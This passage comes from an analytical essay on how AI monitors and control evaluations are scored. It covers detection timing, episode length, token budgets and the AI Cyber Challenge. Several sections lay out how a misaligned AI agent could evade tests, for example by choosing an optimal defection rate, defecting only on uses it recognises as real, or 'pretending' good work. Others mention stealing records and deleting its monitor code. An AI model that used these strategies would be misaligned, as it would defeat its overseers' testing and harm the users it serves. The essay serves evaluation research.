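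Most of the evidence for these replacements came from the people who had proposed them. Lyu, who had proposed none, tested twelve metrics on random and other meaningless scores for 250 data series from a public archive. Each series contains one incident, which typically takes up about 0.3 per cent of it. Lyu counted a metric as having failed on a series if the meaningless scores got at least 90 per cent of the best result from six real detectors. The table gives the share of series on which each metric failed when Lyu used the best of 1, 10 or 41 meaningless runs.

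| Metric | 1 run | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| PA%K, with K at 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 2% | 5% | 8% |

With a single run, every replacement metric stayed below 25 per cent, the level at which Lyu calls a metric gameable. Affiliation F1 passed that level when the best of only three runs was counted, and the ROC metrics passed it with the best of about ten. Repeated attacks produce the same best-of-many effect, but here it raises the detector's score. A developer who tries 40 versions of a monitor and publishes the best one benefits from this effect even without intending to deceive anyone.

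The metrics give different results because luck affects some more than others. The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a randomly chosen moment in an incident gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal moment. It averages 0.5 when the scores are meaningless, but with only one incident per series it varies widely, and the best of many runs can reach 0.9. Precision can't vary as much. If 0.3 per cent of moments belong to an incident, about 0.3 per cent of random flags will be right, and even the luckiest of 41 runs rarely gets far above that. Affiliation F1 can be high for a poor detector even without luck. A typical random run scores 0.68, and a detector that is off by four times the length of the incident can score nearly as well as the best real ones.

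Lyu repeated the test on five other benchmarks, and again no replacement was gameable with a single run. With 41 runs, the results varied by benchmark. On one, the real detectors were so good that meaningless scores rarely came close to theirs. On another, even some of the precision-based metrics reached 25 per cent. Lyu chose the six real detectors, and weak ones would have made the target too easy to hit. But on the series where the ROC and affiliation metrics failed, the real detectors had scored between 0.97 and 1, so better detectors could hardly have changed those results.

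Under Gim and Min's own remedy, decaying credit, the first flag still earns credit for the whole incident, but the credit shrinks by a fixed proportion with every moment of delay. On data from a Mars rover, this reversed the order of the four detectors they compared. Under point adjustment, Anomaly Transformer came first with 0.94, followed by random scores with 0.91, GDN with 0.83 and USAD with 0.76. When the credit shrank by 30 per cent per moment, USAD came first with 0.44, followed by GDN with 0.35, random scores with 0.31 and Anomaly Transformer with 0.17. Shrinking the credit by 10 per cent per moment also produced this reversed order.

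Gim and Min conclude that the decay solves the overestimation problem, but random scores beat all three real detectors under decaying credit on two of their datasets, one from satellites and one from a water treatment plant. On the water plant data, the random scores had come last under point adjustment. A likely reason is that a detector that flags often enough will flag something early in every incident, so rewarding speed does not penalise guessing unless the score also penalises false alarms heavily enough.

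### Timing tests for AI monitors

Some tests of monitors for AI agents now use similar rules. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested four monitors on 216 model-written records of coding agents. In half of the records, the agent begins a violation, such as sending out data or deleting files, at a step the researchers labelled. The monitor reads each proposed action before it runs, and only its first alarm counts. An alarm is in time if it comes at the step where the violation begins or within the next three steps, which the researchers chose as a typical time for a person or an automatic switch to stop the agent.

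Their main score is the share of *detected* violations that the monitor detected in time. Multiplying it by the share detected at all gives the share of all violations caught in time:

| Monitor | Alarm at any time | Of those, in time | Caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95% | 89% | 85% |
| 847 fixed text patterns | 86% | 23% | 20% |
| Patterns first, model if unsure | 76% | 40% | 30% |
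| 23 categories of forbidden action | 24% | 8% | 2% |

The pattern monitor scores higher than the hybrid when an alarm at any time counts, but lower when the alarm must meet the deadline. The middle column can also mislead, because it leaves out missed violations. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the monitor, 97 per cent of detections were in time, compared with 89 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini. But o4-mini detected fewer violations, so both caught about 85 per cent of all violations in time.

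Most of the pattern monitor's alarms came too early, although Felicia and colleagues describe its failure as a "Forensics Trap", in which ordinary metrics reward alarms that come too late to help. On average, its first alarm preceded the violation by five steps, and it also raised an alarm in 78 per cent of the harmless records. How to score a premature alarm depends on what happens after it. If every alarm stops the agent, a premature one does prevent the violation, by luck, but the monitor also stops most of the company's harmless work. If an employee looks, finds nothing and lets the agent continue, the monitor might still flag the real violation later, but it would get no credit for this under a rule that counts only the first alarm.

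Early alarms can also deserve credit. *Dream2Discern* (2026), which tries to predict when a team of AI agents will fail at its task, measures delay from the start of the run, so an alarm at the first step earns the most credit. That makes sense for a forecast, but it would reward a monitor meant to recognise a theft for flagging everyone at the start.

The scores depend heavily on the length of the deadline. In a larger set of 1,278 records, the share of the language model's detections that were in time rose from 34 per cent with a one-step deadline to 91 per cent with a ten-step deadline, though the ranking of the four monitors did not change. The records average fewer than 13 steps, so a ten-step deadline comes close to giving late detections full credit. Extending the deadline from two steps to three added 11 percentage points for the language model, and moving the labelled start of the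 violation one step later would have a similar effect. Reviewers agreed well, but not perfectly, on where violations began, and the start may be much harder to identify in a real incident.

An average delay also depends on how the scoring rule counts harms that the monitor never notices. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting abnormal conditions in reinforcement learning, counts each miss as a delay of 334 steps, the full time remaining. In one of its tests, the detector with the better area under the ROC curve (0.70) had an average delay of 323 steps, while one that barely beat chance (0.53) averaged 73. The first detector gave abnormal moments higher scores, but its alarm threshold was so strict that the scores rarely crossed it in time. Leaving out the misses could have made it look fast, because a detector that catches one harm promptly and misses 19 others has a short average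 delay on the harms it catches.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge used decaying credit with a deadline at the end. Seven teams entered programs that searched real open-source software for flaws, most of them planted by the organisers, and tried to repair them without human help. There was no live attacker, so the clock started when the organisers handed out the code. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), the time multiplier was

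τ = 0.5 + time remaining / (2 × total time).

The time multiplier, τ, fell from 1 at the start to 0.5 at the deadline, after which a submission earned nothing. A proof of a flaw, meaning an input that reliably crashes the software, earned 2τ points, and a working patch earned 6τ. In a 12-hour challenge, a proof submitted after three hours had a multiplier of 0.5 + 9/24, or 0.875, and earned 1.75 points. A patch submitted after six hours earned 6 × 0.75, or 4.5 points. Teams could earn further points for judging whether reported flaws were real and for correctly linking a proof, a patch and a report of the same flaw, but they lost points for wrong links.

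An accuracy multiplier then applied to the team's whole score for the challenge:

1 − (1 − r)^4,

where r is the share of its counted submissions that were accurate.

- With r = 0.9, the multiplier is 1 − 0.1^4 = 0.9999.
- With r = 0.5, it is 1 − 0.5^4 = 0.9375.
- With r = 0.4, it is 1 − 0.6^4 = 0.8704.

A team that was wrong one time in ten therefore lost almost nothing, and one that was wrong half the time lost about 6 per cent. The organisers wanted to discourage guessing without making teams afraid to experiment. The rules rewarded repair most. Even a last-minute patch earned 3 points, more than a proof submitted immediately. A team that waited an hour to check a patch in a 12-hour challenge lost only a quarter of a point.

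The teams adjusted their programs to these incentives. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the code and results of all seven finalists and found that every program submitted its proofs as soon as possible, because correct duplicates did not count against accuracy. Patches were riskier, and the three programs that sometimes patched a suspected flaw without a proof all held those patches back. One waited until half the time had passed, which cut the patch's value to 4.5 points, and another until 30 minutes before the deadline, when a patch was worth little more than 3. Re-scoring the final under full credit would therefore undervalue these two teams' judgement, since they would have had even less reason to hurry under that rule. Under a one-hour deadline, they would have had to submit earlier or not at all.

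Accuracy did affect the ranking. Theori, the third-placed team, earned about 227 points before the accuracy penalty and Trail of Bits about 220. Theori then lost 16.3 points and Trail of Bits 0.6, so Trail of Bits took second place with 219.4 points to Theori's 210.7. Theori's penalty of about 7 per cent was still mild, since only 32 per cent of its patches were correct. A software maintainer who had to read all those patches might have deducted more. Most of the incorrect patches came in bursts on one or two challenges, and the multiplier applies to each challenge separately, so they did not lower Theori's scores on the others.

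Zhang and colleagues name stability and accuracy as the deciding factors. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored 392.8 points largely because its program kept running through all seven phases of the final, while Trail of Bits' program stopped working after the third phase and Theori's after the fourth. In *AIxCC finals* (2025), written before the results, Trail of Bits predicted that the teams' risk tolerance and grasp of the scoring rules would probably matter most. The prediction was roughly right for second and third place but not for first.

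Speed probably mattered less, although the published breakdown doesn't show how many points teams lost to delay. DARPA put the average time to patch a flaw at 45 minutes. If that is the time from the start of a challenge, the average patch lost about 3 per cent of its value in a 12-hour challenge and 6 per cent in a 6-hour one. Such losses could not explain Team Atlanta's lead of nearly 80 per cent. But they are similar to the 4 per cent gap between second and third place, so a different penalty for delay might have changed that order too.

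### What a late catch is worth

A late catch has some value if the company can still do something useful with it. When the employee in the server game investigates the alarm at step 40, the agent has already stolen the records, but the company can find out whose they were, warn those customers, change the stolen passwords and stop the agent before it steals anything else. A rule that gives no credit for this catch scores it the same as a theft that the company never discovers.

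Late detection can also deter attacks. An employee who expects the company to discover a theft next week may decide against it today, even if the records could not be recovered by then. This works only on an adversary with something to lose, which an outsider with a throwaway account may not have. A test must likewise give the red team something to lose. If the red team wins for good once the last record is out, it can ignore later audits, and the recorded play will show no deterrence. An evaluator who later adds credit for late detection because it deters attacks is assuming that effect without having measured it.

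Some harms can be undone. Felicia and colleagues begin with a coding assistant that wiped a startup's production database in July 2025, and they treat the damage as irreversible. If a company kept hourly backups out of the agent's reach, it might lose an hour's work, and an alarm ten minutes after the deletion would be almost as useful as one after ten seconds. The deadline for detecting the deletion would then depend on how long the company keeps its backups, though backups don't help with a leak.

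*Navigating the Metric Maze* points out that a late detection in a real-time system may be worthless because nobody can fix the problem any more. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) also warns that a technically correct response may achieve nothing if it arrives too late. Giving late detections full credit also favors monitors that wait. A monitor that reads the complete record after the agent has finished has more evidence than one that must decide at every step, so it will often catch more. A company that chose between them by total catches could end up with a monitor that is excellent at investigating afterward when it needed one that could intervene in time. However, Sørbø and Ruocco consider the difference between early and late detection irrelevant for work that is always retrospective, such as diagnosing a patient from a finished heart recording.

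Reducing credit over time is easiest to defend when the reduction matches the damage done before detection. The latency-aware rule does this for harms that grow in proportion to how long they last and stop when someone notices them. The AI Cyber Challenge's floor of one half is harder to interpret as damage, since nothing suggests that a flaw patched at the deadline has done half its harm. The floor works better as an incentive, because slow programs can still earn points by continuing to work.

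In the server game, the copying takes 20 steps and the episode runs for another 29. If the monitor has a 5 per cent chance of noticing at each step, the company will learn of the theft before the episode ends 92 per cent of the time, but it will raise an alarm before the last records leave only 62 per cent of the time. If the agent copies at a steady rate and an alarm stops it at once, the company saves 36 per cent of the records on average. If the employees need five more steps to shut the agent down, they stop the copying before it finishes 51 per cent of the time and save an average of 21 per cent of the records. A manager deciding whether to trust the agent with the database needs the 51 and 21 per cent figures, while the 92 per cent is more useful to whoever has to notify the customers.

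## Choosing the length of an episode

The server game lasts 60 steps only because the evaluator picked that number. A longer game gives the red team more chances to do harm and the blue team more chances to catch it, so it isn't obvious which way the score will move.

### A race between theft and detection

Suppose the agent tries to steal the customer records at every step. On each attempt, the monitor catches the agent with probability c, and the theft succeeds with probability h. Otherwise the attempt fails unnoticed and the game continues. The first catch or successful theft ends the game. If neither has happened after T steps, the evaluator counts a win for the blue team.

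The earlier formula for repeated attempts with detection applies here, with steps in place of attempts:

P(red wins) = h / (c + h) × [1 − (1 − c − h)^T].

The part in square brackets is the probability that either team has won by step T, and h / (c + h) is the red team's share of those wins.

With c = 0.04 and h = 0.01, the red team wins one in five of the games that have a winner. The table shows the outcomes at three episode lengths and the safety score under three rules for scoring unfinished games.

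| | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red team steals the records | 8.0% | 18.5% | 20.0% |
| Blue team catches it | 32.1% | 73.8% | 80.0% |
| Unfinished | 59.9% | 7.7% | 0.0% |
| **Safety score if unfinished games** | | | |
| count as blue-team wins | 92.0% | 81.5% | 80.0% |
| are left out | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| count as red-team wins | 32.1% | 73.8% | 80.0% |

The agent and the monitor are the same in every column. Most of the 92.0 per cent comes from games that the evaluator stopped before either side had won. The three rules agree once nearly every game has a winner, which takes about 3 / (c + h) steps, or 60 here.

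A short game can also make the worse of two systems look better. Suppose the company restricts the agent's access so that a theft succeeds at only 0.1 per cent of steps, but also switches to a cheap monitor that catches the agent at only 0.1 per cent of steps. The red team now wins half of all finished games instead of a fifth. But few games finish within 50 steps, so the safety score at that length is 95.2 per cent, compared with 81.5 per cent for the original system. The new system scores higher until step 255, after which its score falls below the original's and continues towards 50 per cent. The new system would be the better choice for a single 50-step job after which the company retires the agent, but the original would be better for an agent that maintains servers all year, because it will take far more than 255 steps.

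Dividing the year into short sessions doesn't avoid the problem. If a catch in any session ends the agent's service, five sessions of 10 steps are equivalent to one game of 50 steps. The original system would score 92.0 per cent in a 10-step test, but the chance of a theft somewhere in the five sessions is 18.5 per cent. (The sum is different if the game continues after a catch.)

### What to do with unfinished games

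Counting an unfinished game as a blue-team win makes sense if the real job would have ended at the same point. If the evaluator stopped the game because of the cost of running the models, the result is unknown.

Leaving out unfinished games makes the score 80 per cent at every length. The blue team's chance of a catch by step T is c / (c + h) times the same square bracket as in the red team's formula. Dividing the catches by all finished games cancels the bracket and leaves c / (c + h). But at 10 steps the evaluator would discard 60 games in every 100. The score would also measure something different, which is how often the blue team wins if play continues until one side wins.

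It also depends on the model's assumptions that c and h stay constant and that steps are independent. But thefts often take preparation. If a theft is impossible during the first 20 steps and the rates are as before from then on, every finished 10-step game is a catch, and the score is 100 per cent whether or not the evaluator leaves out unfinished games. In a very long game, 44 per cent of agents would reach step 21 uncaught, a fifth of those would succeed, and the score would be 91 per cent.

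Differences between red teams can also distort the score when episodes are short. Suppose half of the episodes have a reckless red team, which the monitor catches at 18 per cent of steps and which succeeds at 2 per cent. The other half have a patient red team, which is caught at 0.5 per cent of steps and succeeds at 0.5 per cent. With no step limit, the blue team would win 90 per cent of the reckless episodes and 50 per cent of the patient ones, an average of 70 per cent. If the evaluator leaves out unfinished episodes, the blue team's score is 86 per cent with a limit of 10 steps, 79 per cent with 50 and 71 per cent with 200. The score is higher with a short limit because the reckless episodes finish sooner and so make up most of the episodes counted.

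A better way to use unfinished games is to estimate the two rates directly. In 100 ten-step games with the original system, the evaluator would expect about 32 catches and 8 thefts over 803 steps. Dividing each count by 803 recovers the rates of 0.04 and 0.01, which the formula can use to calculate the score at any length. Unfinished games still contribute to the estimates because their steps are included in the total. With only 8 thefts, however, the theft rate h could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 2 per cent. The evaluator should also calculate the rates separately for early and late steps, since a large difference would make the formula unreliable beyond the steps played.

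If the evaluator publishes when and how each game ended, readers can re-score the test at any shorter episode length, although the red team chose its recorded moves for the longer episode.

### The CAGE Challenges

The CAGE Challenges are public contests for programs that defend a simulated company network. Catching the attacker does not end the game. The attacker starts on one user's computer and can never be fully removed from it, and the defender loses points until the last step. Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, describe penalties of 0.1 to 1 point for a machine that the attacker controls, depending on the machine's importance, and 10 points for disrupting the critical "operational server". The defender also loses 1 point whenever it restores a machine to its original state, because this interrupts people's work.

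*Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (Foley and Highnam, 2024) reports results for the program that won the first contest. The program played 1,000 games at each length against each of two attackers. One attacker knew the layout of the network and took an almost direct route to the operational server, while the other had to explore.

| Length | Loss to informed attacker | Per step | Loss to exploring attacker | Per step |
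|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 steps | 2.83 | 0.094 | 2.66 | 0.089 |
| 50 steps | 3.56 | 0.071 | 3.22 | 0.064 |
| 100 steps | 8.09 | 0.081 | 4.58 | 0.046 |

At 30 steps the two attackers look almost equally dangerous, with a difference of 6 per cent. At 100 steps the informed attacker does 77 per cent more damage. Subtracting each row from the next shows that most of this gap opens after step 50. Between steps 31 and 50, the defender lost about 0.04 points per step to the informed attacker and 0.03 to the exploring one. Over the next 50 steps, the loss to the informed attacker rose to 0.09 per step, while the loss to the exploring attacker stayed at 0.03. An evaluator who stopped at 50 steps and extrapolated from the rate since step 31 would have predicted a loss of 5.4 points to the informed attacker at 100 steps, a third less than the actual loss.

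We can't tell from the averages why the losses rose. Since each step of disruption takes 10 points from the defender, Foley and Highnam infer that on average the attacker never compromises the operational server. But disrupting the server for 40 steps in one game out of 100 would add 4 points to the average loss, which is most of the increase between 50-step and 100-step games. A manager would want to know whether the defender was losing a little in every game or nearly everything in a few.

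The second contest added up the losses at all three lengths, which gave longer games more weight because they have more steps in which to lose points. Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond CAGE*, report a total loss of 57.14 for their program, which came second to one that lost 54.57. The 100-step games account for 54 per cent of their total and the 30-step games for 17 per cent. Their program's loss per step hardly changed with length. It was 0.115, 0.121 and 0.115 against the informed attacker, and fell slightly from 0.215 to 0.195 against the exploring one. For this program, a 30-step test would have been a good guide to the 100-step result, but nobody could have known that without playing the longer games.

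A short game can be badly misleading, as the results for some very simple defenders show. The table gives the losses Wolk and colleagues list for these defenders against the exploring attacker.

| Defender | 30 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 33 | 171 | 566 |
| Does nothing | 39 | 268 | 972 |
| Only restores machines | 44 | 86 | 193 |

Restoring machines is the worst of the three policies at 30 steps but the best by a wide margin at 100. An evaluator who saw only the 30-step results might conclude that it is better to leave the attacker alone. The ranking probably changes because the exploring attacker takes a while to reach anything valuable, while the defender loses points for restorations from the start. In the last 50 steps, the idle defender lost about 14 points per step, so the attacker must have been disrupting the operational server almost constantly.

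The same thing happened on a smaller scale among serious entries. At 30 steps, three of the programs that Wolk's team built lost 6.31, 6.43 and 6.46 against the exploring attacker, which is nearly a tie. At 100 steps they lost 24.31, 18.24 and 19.45, so the program that lost the least at 30 steps lost the most at 100.

Even scores from episodes of the same length may not be comparable. After the second contest closed, the organisers fixed two bugs, one of which had made an attack fail on two of the users' machines. Bates and colleagues therefore retrained the winning program on the corrected version before using the program as a baseline.

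### Token and time budgets

When an AI model attacks a simulated network, evaluators often limit the episode by tokens, the small pieces of text that the model reads and writes. The AI Security Institute (AISI) built a network called The Last Ones, in which a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI limits each run to 100 million tokens. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit, so 3 in 10 is its success rate with 100 million tokens, and an attacker who let it run longer could expect a higher rate.

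These networks have no active defenders, so c is zero and the race model reduces to the formula for repeated attempts without detection. The red team's chance of winning approaches 100 per cent as the game gets longer, and any safety score from such a test is just the share of runs in which the attacker ran out of budget.

Real models do worse than this formula predicts, because they get stuck. AISI and the security company Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than usual on a set of smaller hacking tasks. The models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* adds that a model with a 5 per cent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent at 50 million. If the chance of success per token were constant and the same for every task, 25 times as many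 tokens would raise 5 per cent to 72 per cent. Instead, each doubling added roughly the same number of percentage points, about five in this example. The tasks probably vary widely in difficulty, as in CAISI's repeated attempts.

A developer who considers 20 per cent too dangerous would therefore release this model after a 2-million-token test but hold it back after a 50-million-token one. AISI asks evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, time and money, so that readers can tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a short test. The results may not apply to other work, however. AISI notes that the research organisation METR found signs that the gains may stop at high budgets for some software engineering tasks.

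Longer runs also cost more, and Irregular suggests dividing the total cost of all runs by the number of successes. This cost per success is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish anything. As the budget grows, it falls because more runs succeed, then rises when the extra tokens go mostly to stuck runs. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for estimating what an attack would cost, but it may be too small for estimating the most that a rich attacker could achieve.

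The ranking of models can also change as the token budget grows. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on The Last Ones, GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, needed slightly fewer tokens than any other model to reach step 7. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished about level with the older Opus 4.5. A test that ended around step 7 would have ranked GLM-5.2 first. AISI can't tell whether it stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or because it couldn't sustain such a long plan.

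It also matters whether the budget is set in tokens or dollars. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another downloadable model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. If the evaluator gave every model $85 instead, GLM-5.2 would get about 185 million tokens and DeepSeek V4-Pro about 7 billion. The extra tokens may do little for a model that has stalled, but an attacker with a fixed amount of money could buy them.

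A low limit is still useful for tracking progress from model to model. For its narrower hacking tasks, AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens when it estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the resulting estimates understate what models can do. Without the limit, however, the newest models succeed so often that AISI could not calculate the figure. GPT-5.5, for instance, always solved five of the six longest tasks under the limit and always solved the sixth without it. A company that wants to know whether an attacker could break in still needs the result without the limit.

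The opposite problem is a game so long that it no longer separates the contestants, as happened on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both broke in on every completed run, but their median times were 42.6 hours and 15.4 hours respectively (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*; the five hours in the headline was a single run). With a 24-hour limit, GPT-6.2 Astra would have succeeded in at least 6 of its 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in at most 5 of the 11 it completed. The difference between 15 and 43 hours could matter a great deal to a company whose security staff come in every morning.

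Counting only completed runs is a scoring convention. Leaving out a run of GPT-6 Astra is reasonable if a technical fault stopped it, but if the model was stuck, the run should count as a failure and the model's success rate should be below 100 per cent.

### An agent that knows how long the test is

The red team in the race model tries at every step, however long the game is, but a more calculating opponent would take the length into account. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a game in which a company gives an AI coding assistant 1,000 tests and then, if it passes, uses it 10,000 times. Each time, the assistant either writes secure code or "defects" by writing code with a security flaw. It passes if the company sees no defection in any test.

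In a naive analysis, a malicious assistant defects on a fixed share of tasks, say 1 per cent. Its chance of passing over 1,000 tasks is then 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If the company initially gave even odds that the assistant was malicious, a pass would reduce those odds to less than 1 in 20,000.

Now suppose that the malicious assistant knows the rules and chooses its own defection rate, p, but cannot tell a test from a real use. It gains one point for every flaw it gets into real use, and nothing for secure code or for failing the tests. Its expected gain is the chance of passing times the expected number of flaws:

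(1 − p)^1000 × 10,000p.

A higher p means more flaws in use but a smaller chance of being used at all. The gain is largest where its derivative is zero, which happens when

(1 − p)^1000 = 1,000p × (1 − p)^999.

Dividing both sides by (1 − p)^999 leaves 1 − p = 1,000p, so the best rate is p = 1/1,001. The assistant then passes with probability (1,000/1,001)^1000, or 37 per cent, and if it passes it plants an average of 10,000/1,001 flaws, or almost exactly ten. A pass lowers the probability that the assistant is malicious from 50 per cent to 27 per cent, so the company's test is much weaker evidence than the naive analysis suggested.

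Running more tests makes the malicious assistant plant fewer flaws, but doesn't make it easier to catch. With N tests, its best rate of planting flaws is 1/(N + 1), and its chance of passing stays at about 37 per cent for any large N. With 10,000 tests instead of 1,000, it passes about as often but plants one flaw instead of ten. If it had kept to its old rate of 1/1,001, it would have passed 10,000 tests only about once in 22,000 tries. An evaluator who estimated the benefit of a longer test from recorded play, without replaying the game, would wrongly assume that the assistant keeps its old rate.

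The numbers also depend on the payoffs assumed for the assistant. If it gained even slightly more than a thousandth of a point for each piece of secure code in real use, it would never defect, because the risk of losing 10,000 uses would outweigh the gain from the flaws. Nobody knows what a real model's payoffs would be, if it has any, so the 37 per cent is an illustration rather than a forecast.

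Kovařík and colleagues warn against concluding that a large enough test can make the harm as small as one likes. If the assistant can always recognise a test, it can behave well in all of them and defect afterwards, and the number of tests makes no difference. The same can be true if it only occasionally recognises a real use. Suppose that tests never give themselves away, but one real use in 2,000 contains something that could not appear in a test. The assistant can defect on those uses without any risk. Working through the same calculation with this change gives the following results:

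| | 1,000 tests | 2,000 tests | 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing | 61% | 100% | 100% |
| Flaws planted if it passes | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Doubling the number of tests makes a malicious assistant certain to pass, because its best plan is then to wait for a real use that it can recognise. In general, if it can recognise a share Q of real uses, extra tests stop helping once there are about 1/Q tests. After that, the company would do better to make the tests more realistic or remove the clues that identify real uses. If the clues are in the tests instead, the assistant will assume a task without a clue is probably real and may defect on it. Some of those tasks will be tests, so running more tests can still catch it.

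More tests also don't help with flaws the company fails to recognise. Kovařík and colleagues add an action for this, called "pretend", which serves the malicious assistant's aims but looks to the company like good work. If pretending gains the assistant more than good work does, the assistant will never do good work, and it can pretend in every test without failing any.

Long tests can be unfair to well-meaning assistants too. Suppose a well-meaning assistant writes insecure code by mistake on one task in 10,000. It will pass a test of 1,000 tasks 90 per cent of the time, but a test of 10,000 tasks only 37 per cent of the time, the same as the malicious assistant in the basic game. At that length, the result doesn't help the company distinguish the two assistants unless someone can tell from the faulty code whether the mistake was deliberate.

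## Deciding what an audit reveals and what follows from a catch

In the server game, the employee who answers the alarm at step 40 finds customer records on an outside machine. Something harmful has clearly happened, but someone with a stolen password could have done it through the agent's account. If the agent did do it, it may have meant no harm and mistaken the outside address for the company's own backup service. An audit may settle one of these questions and leave the others open.

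The company's response depends on the answers. If the copying was harmful, the company should stop it, whoever was responsible. If the agent did it, restricting that agent makes sense. If the agent meant to steal the records, the company also has to worry about everything else the agent has done and about other copies of the same model that have never set off an alarm.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating AI misbehaviour, calls a bad action a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it, and misalignment if the system knowingly violated the user's intent. In its example, a model deletes the code that monitors it. If the model was only trying to make a program faster, a filter that asks a person to approve deletions should be enough. If it was trying to escape oversight, it will look for a way around the filter, and the company needs stronger and more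 expensive safeguards.

Many games skip the question of what follows a catch by giving the blue team the win at the first one. That rule assumes the company would retire the agent for good after one incident, which it would probably do only if it believed the agent meant harm. The assumption is safe in the game because the evaluator has told the red team to be malicious, but an employee at the real company can't be sure the agent meant harm.

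### When a catch only blocks the action

In the race between theft and detection, the monitor caught the agent at 4 per cent of steps, a theft succeeded at 1 per cent, and the first catch ended the game. Suppose instead that the employee blocks the action, puts it down to error and lets the agent carry on. The records are then safe after T steps only if no theft has succeeded at any of them, which has probability

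(1 − h)^T.

The table compares this rule (with h = 0.01) to the original rule and to one that removes the agent at the second catch. Games without a theft count as blue-team wins.

| What follows from a catch | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company removes the agent | 92.0% | 81.5% | 80.0% |
| Company removes the agent at the second catch | 90.6% | 70.0% | 64.0% |
| Company only blocks the action | 90.4% | 60.5% | 13.4% |

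The choice among the three rules hardly matters in 10-step games, because few of them include a catch followed by a theft, but in 200-step games it matters more than anything else in the model. An evaluator who tested only short games would conclude that the rules were interchangeable.

Blocking alone still helps. If every attempt the monitor caught would otherwise have succeeded, thefts would succeed at 5 per cent of steps without the monitor, and the records would survive 50 steps only 8 per cent of the time. Blocking raises that to 60.5 per cent, and removing the agent raises it to 81.5 per cent. At 200 steps, most of the monitor's value comes from removing the agent.

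Neither extreme is realistic for a company. Over 200 steps the employee would block about eight attempts, and after blocking seven, nobody would think the eighth was a mistake. But a company that retired its agent after every incident might not keep an agent for long. Its response should depend on how strongly each catch suggests bad intent.

### How much a catch reveals about intent

The strength of such evidence can be expressed as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the agent is misaligned divided by its probability if the agent is honest. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this ratio:

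odds after the catch = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Suppose the company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its agent is misaligned, which is odds of 1 to 9. A misaligned agent would do something harmful in 1 of 50 tasks, and an honest one would do so by mistake in 1 of 1,000. The likelihood ratio of a catch is 0.02 / 0.001 = 20, so one catch raises the odds to 20 to 9, a probability of 69 per cent. A second catch raises them to 400 to 9, or 98 per cent.

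If honest agents make harmful mistakes in 1 of 100 tasks, the ratio is only 2. One catch then raises the suspicion to 18 per cent, two raise it to 31 per cent, and it takes eight to get above 95 per cent. The employee might see the same log in both cases, so the company can't decide from the log alone whether to retire the agent. It also needs to know how often honest agents make harmful mistakes, which a test with only malicious agents can't measure.

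The starting suspicion also matters, and it is usually a guess. If it is 1 per cent and the likelihood ratio is 20, one catch raises the suspicion to 17 per cent and a second raises it to 80 per cent.

Even with good estimates of the rates, the simple calculation can mislead. It covers only one task. If the agent had also completed 99 tasks harmlessly, and the monitor would have caught any harm in them, the suspicion after one catch would be 25 per cent instead of 69. The calculation also requires the monitor to be equally good at catching thefts and mistakes. If it catches half of honest mistakes but only a fifth of deliberate thefts, because thieves try to hide, the ratio falls from 20 to 8 and the suspicion to 47 per cent.

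Multiplying by 20 twice also requires the two catches to be independent. An honest agent with the wrong backup address in its notes will send records there every night. A second catch would then be almost certain whether or not the agent was honest, so it should hardly change the odds.

Published work suggests that judges can flag honest models surprisingly often. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) examines emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow, harmful material makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. For comparison, the researchers trained a small Llama model on unpopular aesthetic preferences, which are odd but harmless. An AI judge still counted 5.9 per cent of its coherent answers as misaligned. If a suspect model had a rate of 12 per cent under the same judge, each bad answer would have a likelihood ratio of only about 2. When the researchers re-scored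 identical answers with different judges and slightly different cut-offs, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent.

### Inspection games

Game theorists have studied the consequences of a catch since the Cold War, when the question was how to police arms-control treaties. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources faces someone who is tempted to break the rules. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, describe a simple version in which both sides choose at the same time. The violator gains l by getting away with it and pays a fine f if caught, and an inspection detects a violation with probability λ. If the inspector inspects with probability q, a violation is worth

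(1 − λq) × l − λq × f.

This is zero when q = l / (λ(l + f)). The inspector inspects at this rate in equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its plan.

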